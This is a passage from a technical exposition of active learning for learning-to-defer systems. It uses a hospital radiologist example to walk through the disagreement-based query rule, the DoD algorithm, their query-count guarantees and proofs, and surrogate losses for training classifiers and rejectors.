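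The hospital never asked the radiologist about images 7 and 8, although the final system defers both. Every candidate deferred them, so the radiologist must read them correctly if a perfect pair exists. Otherwise, this inference fails, and the algorithm would never query the images that could expose the mistake.

### The guarantee

Proposition 3 of Charusaie and colleagues states how many queries the rule needs when the perfect pair is unique. It uses a version of the disagreement coefficient adapted to deferral systems. Let $B((h^*,r^*),t)$ be the set of pairs whose final answers, counting whoever gives them, differ from those of the perfect system on at most a share $t$ of cases. Then

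$$\Theta=\sup_{t>0}\frac{P\big(X\in\mathrm{DIS}(B((h^*,r^*),t))\big)}{t}.$$

The numerator is the fraction of images on which the rejectors differ, and $t$ measures how often the systems' answers differ. In the eight-image example, the pairs that give a wrong answer on at most one image use the rejectors $r_4$ to $r_9$. These rejectors differ on five images, so the ratio is $(5/8)/(1/8)=5$. Larger values of $t$ give smaller ratios, so $\Theta=5$.

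The proposition says that the algorithm returns a pair with deferral loss at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds of $k$ queries each, where

$$k=O\Big(\Theta^2\Big[(d(H)+d(R))\log\Theta+\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}+\log\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big]\Big).$$

The number of queries therefore grows only slightly faster than $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, much as in CAL.

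### Why the region halves

The proof has four steps. Write $\Delta_i$ for the share of all cases that lie in the disagreement region before a given round.

1. The surviving pairs rarely err inside the region. The $k$ queries are a random sample from the region, and every pair that survives the round made no errors on them. A generalization bound from Mozannar and Sontag limits how often such a pair can err on the rest of the region. The bound is a sum of three terms, for chance, the classifier class and the rejector class, and each shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{k}$. The chosen $k$ is large enough to make each term at most $1/(6\Theta)$, so a survivor errs on at most a share $1/(2\Theta)$ of the region.

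2. The region halves. A surviving pair can err only by deferring an image that the radiologist gets wrong. The perfect pair must keep that image, so the two rejectors differ on it and it lies in the region. A survivor therefore makes no errors outside the region, and its deferral loss over all cases is at most $\Delta_i/(2\Theta)$. Because the perfect system always gives the true label, this loss is also the share of cases on which the two systems' answers differ. All survivors thus lie in $B((h^*,r^*),\Delta_i/(2\Theta))$. As in CAL, the definition of the coefficient then limits the new region to a share $\Theta\cdot\Delta_i/(2\Theta)=\Delta_i/2$ of all cases.

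3. Repeated halving makes the region small. After $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ rounds, rounded up, it holds at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. Each round has a small chance of failing, and the proof sets these chances so that they sum to less than $\delta$.

4. A small region means a small loss. The perfect pair never leaves the version space, because the radiologist is right on everything it defers. Any other survivor errs only where its rejector differs from $r^*$, which happens on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases.

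Uniqueness keeps $\Theta$ finite, though none of these steps uses it directly. Suppose two perfect pairs have rejectors that differ on, say, 10 percent of images. The two pairs still give the same answer on every image, so both belong to $B((h^*,r^*),t)$ however small $t$ is. The numerator in the definition of $\Theta$ then stays at 0.1 or more as $t$ goes to zero, which makes $\Theta$ infinite.

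Only the rejector needs to be unique for this purpose. Two classifiers that differ only on deferred images can both form perfect pairs with the same rejector, but this does not affect the region, which depends only on the rejectors.

### The squared coefficient

Charusaie and colleagues do not discuss why their query count contains $\Theta^2$ instead of $\Theta$, but the square appears to come from the bound used in step 1. That bound is of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the batch size $k$ must be proportional to $\Theta^2$ to bring it down to $1/(2\Theta)$. Bounds of this form also cover noisy problems. Here every surviving rejector fits the sample perfectly, and the standard bound for that case shrinks like $1/k$, up to a logarithmic factor. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) gives this bound for flat boundaries through the origin. With a bound of that order,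 a batch size roughly proportional to $\Theta$ would be enough.

The same substitution removes the classifier class from the count. Pairs in $V_0$ never err on the images they keep, so only the choice of rejector can cause an error. A batch on the order of $\Theta\,(d(R)\log\Theta+\log(1/\delta'))$ should then halve the region, where $\delta'$ is the chance of failure allowed in that round. Charusaie and colleagues do not state this smaller count, which is an inference from the proof.

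For ordinary active learning, Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in *Active Learning*, prove the halving with and without noise. With $N$ candidate models, $n$ rounds and a total failure probability of $\delta$, their noise-free algorithm needs $2\theta\ln(nN/\delta)$ labels per round. Their version for noisy data needs $32\,\theta^2\ln(2nN/\delta)$ if each round may fail with probability $\delta/n$. With $\theta=10$, 1,000 candidates, seven rounds and $\delta=0.05$, these are about 240 and 40,000 labels per round. The extra factor of $\theta$ makes the second number ten times larger, and most of the remaining difference comes from the larger constant.

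In some problems the $\theta^2$ factor has a different source. In *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri, Zilles and Ben-David (2026) study an expert who can confirm some positive cases but gives no information about others. As in the deferral rule, only one kind of answer removes candidates. Roughly $d\theta$ informative answers halve the region, where $d$ is the VC dimension, but the guaranteed share of positive cases in the region is only about $1/(4\theta)$. The learner may therefore need about $4\theta$ queries for each informative answer, or more if the expert misses some positives, which again adds a second factor of $\theta$.

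The deferral rule avoids these extra queries. Within the region, the radiologist's answer would remove a pair on exactly the images where that pair errs, so a pair that errs often is also likely to be removed quickly.

### A better radiologist makes the rule slower

Even when the perfect rejector is unique, $\Theta$ can be large. Suppose cloudiness scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the hospital uses a single classifier that is right on every image below 0.6 and wrong on half of those above. The radiologist is right on every image above 0.6 and wrong on a fraction $q$ of those below. Each rejector defers everything above some cut-off, so the perfect cut-off is 0.6.

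Lowering the cut-off by $w$ sends more images to the radiologist but adds only $qw$ to the deferral loss. Raising it by $w$ adds $w/2$. The systems within $t$ of perfect therefore have cut-offs between $0.6-t/q$ and $0.6+2t$, which gives

$$\Theta=\frac{1}{q}+2.$$

If the radiologist errs on half of the images below 0.6, $\Theta$ is 4. If the error rate on these images is 5 percent, $\Theta$ is 22, and if it is 1 percent, $\Theta$ is 102. $\Theta$ rises as errors become rarer because only errors remove candidates, and a radiologist who errs on 5 percent of these images makes one error every 20 queries on average.

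The rule can still do much better than random sampling. With $q=0.05$, every surviving pair has a deferral loss of at most 0.001 only once the hospital has seen an error on an image that scores between 0.58 and 0.60. Random sampling finds such an error after 1,000 images on average. If the hospital instead queries one image at a time from the disagreement region, each error removes the part of the region below it, which is half the region on average. The rule then needs about 88 queries.

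If $q$ is zero, the radiologist never errs. Every cut-off up to 0.6 is then perfect, and no answer can ever tell them apart.

### When more than one system is perfect

Uniqueness fails whenever the class contains two perfect rejectors that differ on images both the classifier and the radiologist get right. In the eight-image example, this would happen if the radiologist read image 6 correctly. A would then be perfect with any of $r_4$, $r_5$, $r_6$ or $r_7$, and images 4, 5 and 6 would stay in the disagreement region no matter how often the hospital queried them.

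Images that the classifier and the expert both get right are very common. Mozannar and Sontag's simulated annotator was right on about 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images and their benchmark network on 90.47 percent, so they were both right on more than 85 percent. A flexible class of rejectors can divide these images between them in many ways without changing any answer.

The formulas for the best rejector have the same ambiguity. Mozannar and Sontag's optimal rule defers when the classifier and the expert are equally likely to be right, while the rule in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* leaves such cases to the classifier. Both rules achieve the lowest possible deferral loss.

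Charusaie and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may not hold in practice and give a counterexample with two images, $x=0$ and $x=1$, each occurring half the time. The true label is $y=x$. The classifiers are $h_1(x)=x$ and $h_2(x)=0$, and the rejectors are $r_1(x)=x$ and $r_2(x)=0$.

The printed description says the expert always answers 0, but the calculation that follows uses an answer of 1 at $x=1$. An answer of 0 there would be wrong, so one query would remove both pairs that defer $x=1$. Only $(h_1,r_2)$ would remain, and the algorithm would succeed. To match the calculation, the corrected version below has the expert answer correctly at $x=1$. The answer at $x=0$ does not matter, because neither rejector defers that image.

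| Pair | At $x=0$ | At $x=1$ | Perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(h_1,r_1)$ | classifier answers 0 | expert answers 1 | yes |
| $(h_1,r_2)$ | classifier answers 0 | classifier answers 1 | yes |
| $(h_2,r_1)$ | classifier answers 0 | expert answers 1 | yes |
| $(h_2,r_2)$ | classifier answers 0 | classifier answers 0 | no |

The labels on file rule out $(h_2,r_2)$ before any query. The other three pairs form $V_0$, and their rejectors differ only at $x=1$, so the disagreement region holds half of all cases. The algorithm queries the expert at $x=1$, and the expert correctly answers 1. No pair is wrong at $x=1$, so the version space and the region stay the same. The algorithm therefore repeats the same query and gets the same answer indefinitely.

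All three surviving pairs are perfect, so the hospital could have stopped before the first query and used any of them. The algorithm fails because it measures progress by the size of the region, which is no longer related to the remaining error. A record of past answers would prevent the repetition when there are only two images, but it would not help with real X-rays. Each query would be a new image from the same large region, and the radiologist would usually read it correctly.

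On such data, the rule may still remove bad pairs when it finds the radiologist's errors, but it loses its guaranteed advantage over random sampling. If the region stays at half of all cases, choosing images from it can at most double the rate at which the hospital finds those errors. To avoid this, Charusaie and colleagues' second algorithm, DoD, queries images on which candidate models of the radiologist's errors disagree, so that correct predictions, as well as errors, eliminate candidates.

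## Querying where possible models of the expert's errors disagree

Disagreement on Disagreements (DoD) learns where the radiologist errs before it considers any classifier or rejector. Each candidate error model $f$ returns 1 for a predicted misreading and 0 otherwise. The name refers to disagreements among these models about where the radiologist disagrees with the true label. Charusaie and colleagues proved that the number of queries grows only slightly faster than $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, even when many systems are perfect.

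### The algorithm

The hospital chooses a class $D$ of error models, along with the classifiers $H$ and rejectors $R$.

1. Start with a version space $V$ that contains every error model in $D$.
2. Draw images at random, skipping those on which all models in $V$ agree, until there are $k$ images on which at least two models differ.
3. Ask the radiologist to read these $k$ images, and compare each answer with the true label.
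4. Discard every error model that was wrong about any of the $k$ outcomes. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $T$ rounds.
5. Collect $n_u$ more random images with true labels. The radiologist does not read these.
6. Return a classifier $h$ and a rejector $r$ for which some surviving error model $f$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n_u}\Big(\mathbb{1}[h(x_i)\neq y_i]\,(1-r(x_i))+f(x_i)\,r(x_i)\Big)=0.$$

Steps 1 to 4 are CAL in batches, with "did the radiologist err?" as the label. The sum in step 6 counts the system's errors on the new images, using $f$'s predictions in place of the radiologist's answers. The sum is zero when the classifier is right on every image the system keeps and $f$ predicts that the radiologist is right on every image the system defers.

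As in CAL, either outcome of a query rules out at least one surviving model. The algorithm also no longer needs a unique perfect system. Although many rejectors can be perfect, any two error models that are correct on every image are the same function. The disagreement region can therefore become empty in cases where the rejector-based rule would stop making progress.

Fitting one error model and querying the images nearest its boundary can fail. *Two faces of active learning* (Dasgupta, 2011) gives an example in which cases lie along a line in four groups. The two outer groups hold 45 percent of cases each and the two inner groups 5 percent each. A small random sample comes mostly from the outer groups, so the first fitted cut-off lands between them, in or near one inner group. The learner then keeps querying that group and never queries the other. It settles on a cut-off with 5 percent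 error, although another has 2.5 percent. A learner that keeps every plausible cut-off would query both inner groups, because those cut-offs disagree on both.

### Why the last step considers every surviving error model

After the last round, several error models usually survive, and the hospital doesn't know which is correct. If it picked one arbitrarily, step 6 might have no solution. Suppose the perfect system defers an image because the classifier gets it wrong and the radiologist would read it correctly. A slightly inaccurate surviving model might predict that the radiologist will misread it. Under that model, keeping and deferring the image are both errors, so the sum cannot be zero unless some other classifier happens to fit.

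The correct error model is never eliminated, because it never mispredicts an outcome. With that model in the sum, the perfect system scores zero. A search over all the remaining error models therefore always has a solution, though it may return a different system justified by a different error model.

In their prose, Charusaie and colleagues describe a simpler procedure, in which one surviving model labels all the new images. This also works if the hospital minimises the sum instead of requiring it to be zero. If the chosen model is wrong on a share $a$ of the new images, the perfect system has a predicted loss of at most $a$, and so does the minimiser. The minimiser's real loss on those images can exceed its predicted loss by at most $a$. Picking one model therefore at most doubles this part of the error, and the hospital avoids searching over three classes at once.

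### The assumptions and the theorem

DoD's guarantee keeps the earlier assumption that some pair in $H\times R$ has zero deferral loss. It replaces uniqueness with the assumption that some $f^*$ in $D$ predicts the radiologist's errors perfectly:

$$P\big(\mathbb{1}[M\neq Y]\neq f^*(X)\big)=0.$$

This is a strong condition, and a radiologist who also relies on the patient's notes can easily violate it.

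Neither assumption implies the other. If the radiologist misreads exactly the images that no classifier in $H$ can fit, a perfect error model may exist, but no perfect system does. A perfect system may exist without a perfect error model if the radiologist errs at random, but only on images that the classifier gets right.

The hospital will sometimes discover that $D$ was too simple, because no model in it will fit all the expert's answers. It can't count on this, however, because DoD, like the rejector-based rule, never queries an image when all the models that fit the earlier answers agree on it.

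Theorem 4 uses the ordinary disagreement coefficient, computed for the class $D$ around $f^*$ and written $\theta_D$ here. It states that DoD returns a system with deferral loss at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, using

$$n_l=O\Big(d(D)\,\theta_D\,\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\log\big(\tfrac{\theta_D}{\delta}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)$$

expert predictions and

$$n_u=O\Big(\frac{\max\{d(H),d(R)\}\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big)$$

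images with true labels only. The classifier and rejector classes affect only the second number, which costs the radiologist no time.

Dasgupta notes that random sampling in a realizable problem needs at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ labels, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. Lowering the target error $\varepsilon$ therefore increases the number of labels needed much faster for random sampling than for DoD.

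The saving depends on $\theta_D$ staying small. For flat boundaries, Wiener and colleagues cite a result that it stays bounded under mild conditions. The cases must have a bounded density over a bounded region, and the true boundary must pass through that region at a point where the density is continuous. Wiener and colleagues also found that bounds based on $\theta_D$ can be too high by a factor of the VC dimension. Their tighter count depends on the smallest set of answers that would leave the same models possible. For a cut-off, the nearest answer on each side is enough.

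### How the proof works

1. The queries locate the error region. A standard guarantee for CAL, from the longer version of Hanneke's survey, says that after $n_l$ queries a surviving error model is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon/4$ of cases, with probability at least $1-\delta/4$.

2. A small mistake in the error model causes only a small deferral loss. Imagine that the radiologist had also read the $n_u$ new images. The returned system has a predicted loss of zero, so it can err only by deferring an image that the radiologist misreads and $f$ expected them to get right. Its real loss on the new images is therefore at most the share of them on which $f$ is wrong. That share is about $\varepsilon/4$, plus a sampling error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n_u}$.

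3. The result carries over to all cases. The generalization bound of Mozannar and Sontag limits how far the loss over all cases can exceed the loss on the $n_u$ images. Its terms for the classifier and rejector classes also shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt{n_u}$, and the theorem chooses $n_u$ large enough to keep the total below $\varepsilon$.

The second step has a small gap as printed. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average can stray from the true average. The inequality applies to an error model fixed in advance, but step 6 of the algorithm picks $f$ after seeing the sample. Applying the inequality to the disagreement region instead closes the gap, because the queries fix that region before the hospital collects the new images. Any surviving $f$ can differ from $f^*$ only inside that region, and $\log_2(4/\varepsilon)$ halvings shrink it to at most $\varepsilon/4$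 of cases.

This repair also suggests that DoD needs fewer true labels than the theorem requires. Every surviving model is correct outside the region, so the returned system makes no real errors on the sampled images there. For systems with no errors on a sample, the standard bound shrinks like $1/n_u$, up to a logarithmic factor, so on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labelled images should be enough, instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Charusaie and colleagues do not claim this smaller number.

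### From a rate to a budget

The theorem gives a rate, and a hospital cannot use it to set a budget. The proof leaves the constant in $n_l$ unspecified, and its printed constants for $n_u$ work only if

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{1}{2^{18}e^4}\approx 7\times10^{-8}.$$

That is one error in about 14 million cases. At this error rate, the formula requires about $3.5\times10^{18}$ labelled images even if $H$ and $R$ both have VC dimension 1. Larger constants would extend the proof to ordinary error rates, so the restriction does not undermine the proven rate.

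The number of queries can be calculated explicitly when $D$ is a finite list. The noise-free algorithm of Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz is the same loop as steps 1 to 4. The next table uses their count of $2\theta\ln(nN/\delta)$ queries per round, rounded up, for $N=1{,}000$ error models and $n=\lceil\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\rceil$ rounds, with 95 percent confidence. The random sampling column uses the earlier formula for 1,000 candidates.

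| Allowed error of the error model | Random sampling | DoD, $\theta_D=2$ | DoD, $\theta_D=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 336 | 1,659 |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 490 | 2,450 |

With a coefficient of 10 and a target of 1 percent, DoD's guarantee is worse than random sampling's. The logarithmic rate gives DoD a better guarantee only when the coefficient is small or the target is strict.

These are upper limits, and DoD may need far fewer queries in practice. If the hospital updates the version space after every answer, DoD also can't do worse than random sampling in the way the table suggests, because it skips only images whose outcome it can already infer. Random sampling would have had to make every query that DoD makes.

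### An expert who errs above a cut-off

Suppose cloudiness scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the radiologist misreads exactly the images that score above an unknown cut-off. Each possible cut-off is a model of the radiologist's errors, and the hospital wants one that is wrong on at most 1 percent of images.

Random sampling needs 299 readings to achieve this with 95 percent confidence, if the hospital takes the lowest score that the radiologist misread as its estimate. The estimate is more than 0.01 too high only if no reading fell within 0.01 above the true cut-off. Each reading misses that strip with probability 0.99, so the hospital needs

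$$0.99^n\le0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx298.07.$$

A better estimate, halfway between the highest score read correctly and the lowest one misread, would reduce this to about 150.

Bisection needs seven queries. The hospital picks an image in the middle of the remaining interval, so each answer halves the interval, and after seven answers its width is $2^{-7}$, or about 0.0078. If the true cut-off is 0.70, the radiologist reads images with scores of 0.50 (right), 0.75 (wrong), 0.625 (right), 0.688 (right), 0.719 (wrong), 0.703 (wrong) and 0.695 (right). The cut-off must then lie between 0.695 and 0.703.

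DoD draws at random from the disagreement region instead of choosing its middle. To see how fast this works, rescale the current region to run from 0 to 1 and let the true cut-off be at $p$. If the drawn image has a score $u$ below $p$, the radiologist reads it correctly, which removes every cut-off below $u$ and leaves a width of $1-u$. If $u$ is above $p$, the radiologist misreads it, which leaves a width of $u$. The average remaining width is

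$$\int_0^p(1-u)\,du+\int_p^1u\,du=\tfrac12+p(1-p)\le\tfrac34.$$

Each query therefore leaves at most three quarters of the region on average, wherever the cut-off is. After 16 queries, the upper bound on the expected width is $0.75^{16}\approx0.01002$, just above the target, and after 17 it is about 0.0075.

An expected width below 1 percent is a weaker guarantee than 95 percent confidence that the width is below 1 percent. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the width exceeds 0.01 is at most its expected value divided by 0.01. An expected width of 0.0005 or less therefore keeps that chance to at most 5 percent, and reaching it takes 27 queries. At the 2.79 minutes per patient that Agarwal and colleagues measured, 27 queries take about an hour and a quarter, compared with almost 14 hours for 299.

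These figures assume that the hospital updates the region after each answer. If it gives the radiologist $k$ images at a time, the nearest queried score on each side of the cut-off is on average at most $1/(k+1)$ of the region away, so one batch leaves an expected width of less than $2/(k+1)$. The next table shows batches that bring the expected width below 1 percent.

| Batches | Images per batch | Total queries |
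|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 17 | 1 | 17 |

Most of the reduction in the number of predictions needed from the radiologist comes from the first update. If retraining the error models takes hours, two or three sessions with the radiologist would therefore still give most of the benefit.

Bisection beats random draws here because it looks for the most informative image, while DoD accepts any informative image. Dasgupta calls the first approach aggressive and the second mellow. In its review of earlier work, *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) states that CAL, a mellow method, makes the fewest label requests possible in a realizable problem among methods that never err. This is consistent with the result for bisection. A learner that must be certain about each image as it arrives has to query whenever its surviving models disagree,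 but bisection can pick any image from the hospital's files and tolerates a small error at the end.

The advantage of bisection is also hard to extend, because cut-offs have a natural middle but a class of neural networks does not.

### The only experiment on DoD

Charusaie and colleagues tested DoD on synthetic data with a single feature $x$, evenly spread between 0 and 1. The true label was 1 whenever $x$ exceeded 0.3 and a coin flip otherwise. The simulated expert was always right below 0.3 and always wrong above it. A perfect system therefore answers 1 above 0.3 and defers everything below. The classifier and rejector classes each contained 100 randomly drawn half-spaces, which are cut-offs when there is only one feature. The researchers measured the error on 1,000 test cases and averaged it over 1,000 random training sets.

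DoD needed fewer expert predictions than staged or joint learning to reach a similar error. The result agrees with the theory, but the problem suits DoD unusually well. The expert's error region has a single boundary, for which the disagreement coefficient is at most 2, and the expert always answers consistently. The expert is also weak exactly where the classifier is strong, so DoD learns the same boundary that the rejector needs.

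The comparison leaves out two useful baselines. The first is random sampling with the same error models, which would have shown how much of the gain came from choosing the queries and how much from assuming a perfect error model. The second is the rejector-based rule, which would have been a fair comparison because every perfect rejector in this problem has the same boundary at 0.3. With this shared boundary, the experiment does not test DoD on the problem that motivated it, in which several different rejectors are perfect. It also involves no human predictions.

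### The cost of ignoring the classifier

DoD does not take into account which images the classifier already gets right. If the classifier is right on 90 percent of images and the error models initially disagree everywhere, about 90 percent of the first queries will be on images the classifier gets right.

Suppose the radiologist misreads every image with a cloudiness score below 0.30, while the classifier is right on every image below 0.80 and wrong on half of those above. Deferring every image above 0.80 to the radiologist gives a perfect system. If the first query is an image with a score of 0.50, the radiologist reads it correctly, which rules out every error cut-off above 0.50. The radiologist must then be right on all images above 0.80, so the hospital could stop after one query. DoD keeps querying because its models still disagree between 0 and 0.50. It may need 14 more queries to bring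 the expected width of that region below 1 percent, all on images that the classifier reads correctly.

The hospital could avoid this waste by checking, after each answer, whether any single system has zero predicted loss under every surviving error model. If one does, the hospital can stop querying, because the correct model is among the survivors and the system therefore makes no real errors on the labelled images. DoD does not include this check, which requires another search over the classifiers and rejectors after every answer.

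An error region can also be more complicated than the rejector the hospital needs. In the eight-image example, the radiologist misread types 2, 3 and 6, which no single cut-off can describe. If $D$ contains all 256 possible patterns of errors, querying one type gives no information about the others, so DoD has to query all eight. The rejector-based rule needed only four queries. Two correct readings, of types 7 and 8, would have been enough to confirm that classifier A with rejector $r_7$ was perfect.

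But if the radiologist had read type 6 correctly, the rejector-based rule would never have finished, while DoD would still have needed only eight queries. DoD is the safer choice when many rejectors are perfect and a simple class can describe the radiologist's errors. It loses its advantage when those errors form a complicated pattern that falls mostly on images the classifier labels well.

Those extra queries are useful if the hospital plans to retrain its classifier around the radiologist's weaknesses. The hospital can also reuse the learned error region with any later classifier, without more readings from the radiologist, as long as the radiologist's habits stay the same.

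## Fitting the classifier and rejector from the learned error region

The last step of DoD is to search for a classifier and a rejector with no predicted errors on the labelled images. This step is pure computation and needs no more work from the radiologist. In the synthetic experiment on DoD, with 100 classifiers and 100 rejectors, a computer could try all 10,000 pairs. Larger classes need a search method, and probably no such method is always fast, even for linear models.

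### Why the exact search is hard

If a perfect linear classifier exists, linear programming finds it in polynomial time. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Who Should Predict?* that adding a linear rejector makes the problem much harder. Even when some linear classifier and rejector together have zero deferral loss, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair with a loss of at most $1/2-\varepsilon$, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, unless NP = RP. Random guessing between two labels gives a loss of $1/2$.

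NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. RP contains the yes-or-no problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, with a limited chance of missing a "yes". Most computer scientists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

The proof uses an expert who answers 0 on every image. The system then answers 1 only where the rejector keeps the image and the classifier answers 1. Each condition holds on one side of a flat boundary, so these images form the intersection of two half-spaces. A fast algorithm for fitting the system could therefore also learn such intersections quickly, but Khot and Saket showed in 2011 that it is hard to learn them even slightly better than guessing.

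This expert is wrong exactly when the true label is 1, so the hospital could identify the error region from its own files without querying the expert. More expert predictions would not make the fitting easier. However, this is a worst-case result, and many real datasets may be easier to fit.

### An integer program for linear models

Mozannar and colleagues also gave an exact method, which is slow in the worst case but practical for moderate amounts of data. For each training image $i$, let $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier errs, $r_i$ be 1 if the rejector defers, and $e_i$ be 1 if the expert errs. The program minimises

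$$\sum_i(\phi_i+r_ie_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi_i\ge t_i-r_i,\quad \phi_i\ge0.$$

The classifier's contribution to the deferral loss is the product $t_i(1-r_i)$, which is nonlinear and so cannot appear in a linear program. Because $t_i$ and $r_i are either 0 or 1, the product equals the larger of 0 and $t_i-r_i$. It can therefore be replaced by a variable $\phi_i$ constrained to be at least 0 and at least $t_i-r_i$, since minimising the sum lowers $\phi_i$ to the larger of the two.

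Three more constraints per image tie $t_i$ and $r_i$ to the two linear boundaries. They assume that the best boundaries leave a small margin around every training image. Without a margin, setting all the rejector's weights to zero would satisfy its constraints.

For $n$ images with $d$ features, the program has $2n$ yes-or-no variables, $n+2d$ continuous variables and $4n$ constraints. With 1,000 images and 30 features, it has 2,000 yes-or-no variables, 1,060 continuous variables and 4,000 constraints. The hospital can limit the radiologist's workload by adding one constraint, such as $\sum_i r_i\le0.2n$.

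To use the program after DoD, the hospital replaces $e_i$ with the error model's prediction $f(x_i)$. Even when no linear pair is perfect, the program finds the best one on the training data. In one such synthetic test with 1,000 cases, the best achievable test error was 7.5 percent. The integer program reached 11.2 percent, and the best earlier method reached 21.4 percent.

### Deferral as an extra class

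Neural networks and large datasets need a surrogate loss instead. Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. For each image, the model produces a score for label 0, a score for label 1 and a score for deferral. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_\perp$ that add up to 1, and the system takes the action with the largest one. The loss on one image is

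$$-\log p_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp(x).$$

The first term rewards a high score for the true label. The second rewards a high score for deferral, but only if the expert was right.

Suppose that images of a certain kind have label 1 with probability 0.7 and label 0 with probability 0.3, and that the radiologist reads them correctly with probability 0.9. The average loss on them is

$$-0.7\log p_1-0.3\log p_0-0.9\log p_\perp.$$

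It is smallest when the three normalised scores are proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Dividing by their sum of 1.9 gives 0.37 for label 1, 0.16 for label 0 and 0.47 for deferral. Deferral has the highest score, so the system defers. This is correct because the radiologist errs on 10 percent of these images and the best classifier errs on 30 percent.

The same calculation works for any probabilities. Deferral gets the largest score exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the best classifier, so minimising the loss over all possible functions gives the best possible system. A surrogate with this property is called Bayes-consistent.

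Dividing the score of 0.47 by $1-0.47$ recovers the radiologist's 0.9 chance of being right. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* repeats an earlier finding that estimates computed this way have no upper limit. For example, if an imperfectly trained model gives deferral a score of 0.6, the estimated chance is 1.5.

### Replacing the missing predictions

As in the CIFAR10H experiment, an error model can supply the expert's answers for training images the radiologist has not read, which is called pseudo-labelling. A hard pseudo-label replaces $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ with $1-f(x)$, which is either 0 or 1. A probabilistic pseudo-label replaces it with $\hat a(x)$, an estimate of the chance the expert is right. If the estimate is correct, the average loss stays the same, because that chance is the average value of $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ on such images.

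An incorrect estimate can change the decision. If the error model gives 0.6 instead of 0.9 in the example, the scores become 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, so the system keeps the images and errs on 30 percent of them instead of 10 percent. The next table compares this mistake with the effect of hard pseudo-labels.

| True chance that the expert is right | Value used in training | Label 1 | Label 0 | Defer | Decision | Error rate |
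|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.47 | defer | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.38 | keep | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1 (hard) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | defer | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.38 | keep | 30% |
| 0.6 | 1 (hard) | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | defer | 40% |

Rounding the mistaken 0.6 up to 1 would have led to the right decision, but only by luck. When 0.6 is the true chance that the radiologist is right, the same rounding makes the system defer to a radiologist who is worse than the classifier.

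A hard pseudo-label of 1 gives deferral a score of 1/2, which no label's score can exceed, and a hard pseudo-label of 0 gives it a score of zero. A sufficiently flexible system will therefore defer almost everywhere the error model predicts a correct reading, however good the classifier is there. With more than two labels, the system can also keep an image it should defer. For example, if the expert is right 40 percent of the time and the classifier 30 percent, the hard pseudo-label is 0 and the system keeps the image.

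DoD assumes that the image determines whether the radiologist errs, so the true probability of error is always 0 or 1 and hard pseudo-labels lose no information. If the radiologist also uses the patient's notes, the hospital needs error probabilities. DoD's error models output only yes or no, so the hospital would have to fit a separate probability model to the answers it collected from the radiologist.

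### How the error model's mistakes affect the deferral loss

Let $\Delta$ be the average absolute difference between $\hat a(x)$ and the true chance that the expert is right. With a yes-or-no error model, the system with the lowest predicted loss has a true loss that exceeds the best system's by at most twice the error model's error rate. The same argument works for probabilities, so the excess is then at most $2\Delta$.

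The guarantee for DoD assumes a perfect error model, which keeps this loss small. With hard pseudo-labels and an inconsistent expert, $\Delta$ may be large no matter how many readings the hospital buys. For images that the radiologist reads correctly 60 percent of the time, a pseudo-label of 1 is off by 0.4 and a pseudo-label of 0 by 0.6.

The actual loss is often much lower than $2\Delta$. When the system can fit any function, a mistaken estimate matters only if it falls on the wrong side of the classifier's chance of being right. In the example, the estimate moved from 0.9 to 0.6, crossing the classifier's 0.7. If the classifier had been right 95 percent of the time, the system would have kept the images under either estimate.

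### What a surrogate costs in data

Charusaie and colleagues showed how to build a surrogate for deferral from any standard loss $\ell$ for classification. Let $c(i)$ be the cost of action $i$, where the actions are the $K$ labels and deferral, and let $g(x)$ be the model's scores. The surrogate is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K+1}\Big[\max_j c(j)-c(i)\Big]\,\ell(i,g(x)).$$

If each error has a penalty of 1, the true label gets a weight of 1, as does deferral when the expert is right, and everything else gets 0. Using the logarithmic loss for $\ell$ gives Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, and a squared loss gives another. The resulting surrogate is Bayes-consistent for deferral whenever $\ell$ is Bayes-consistent for ordinary classification.

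Bayes-consistency describes only what happens at the exact minimum. A calibration bound describes what happens near it. For the logarithmic version, with $\tilde L$ for the average surrogate loss, $C$ for the largest possible cost, and stars for the lowest values that any functions can achieve,

$$\frac{(L-L^*)^2}{16\,C K}\;\le\;\tilde L-\tilde L^*.$$

With two labels and a largest cost of 1, the denominator is 32. To guarantee a deferral loss within 0.05 of the best, the hospital must bring the surrogate loss to within about 0.00008 ($0.05^2/32$) of its minimum.

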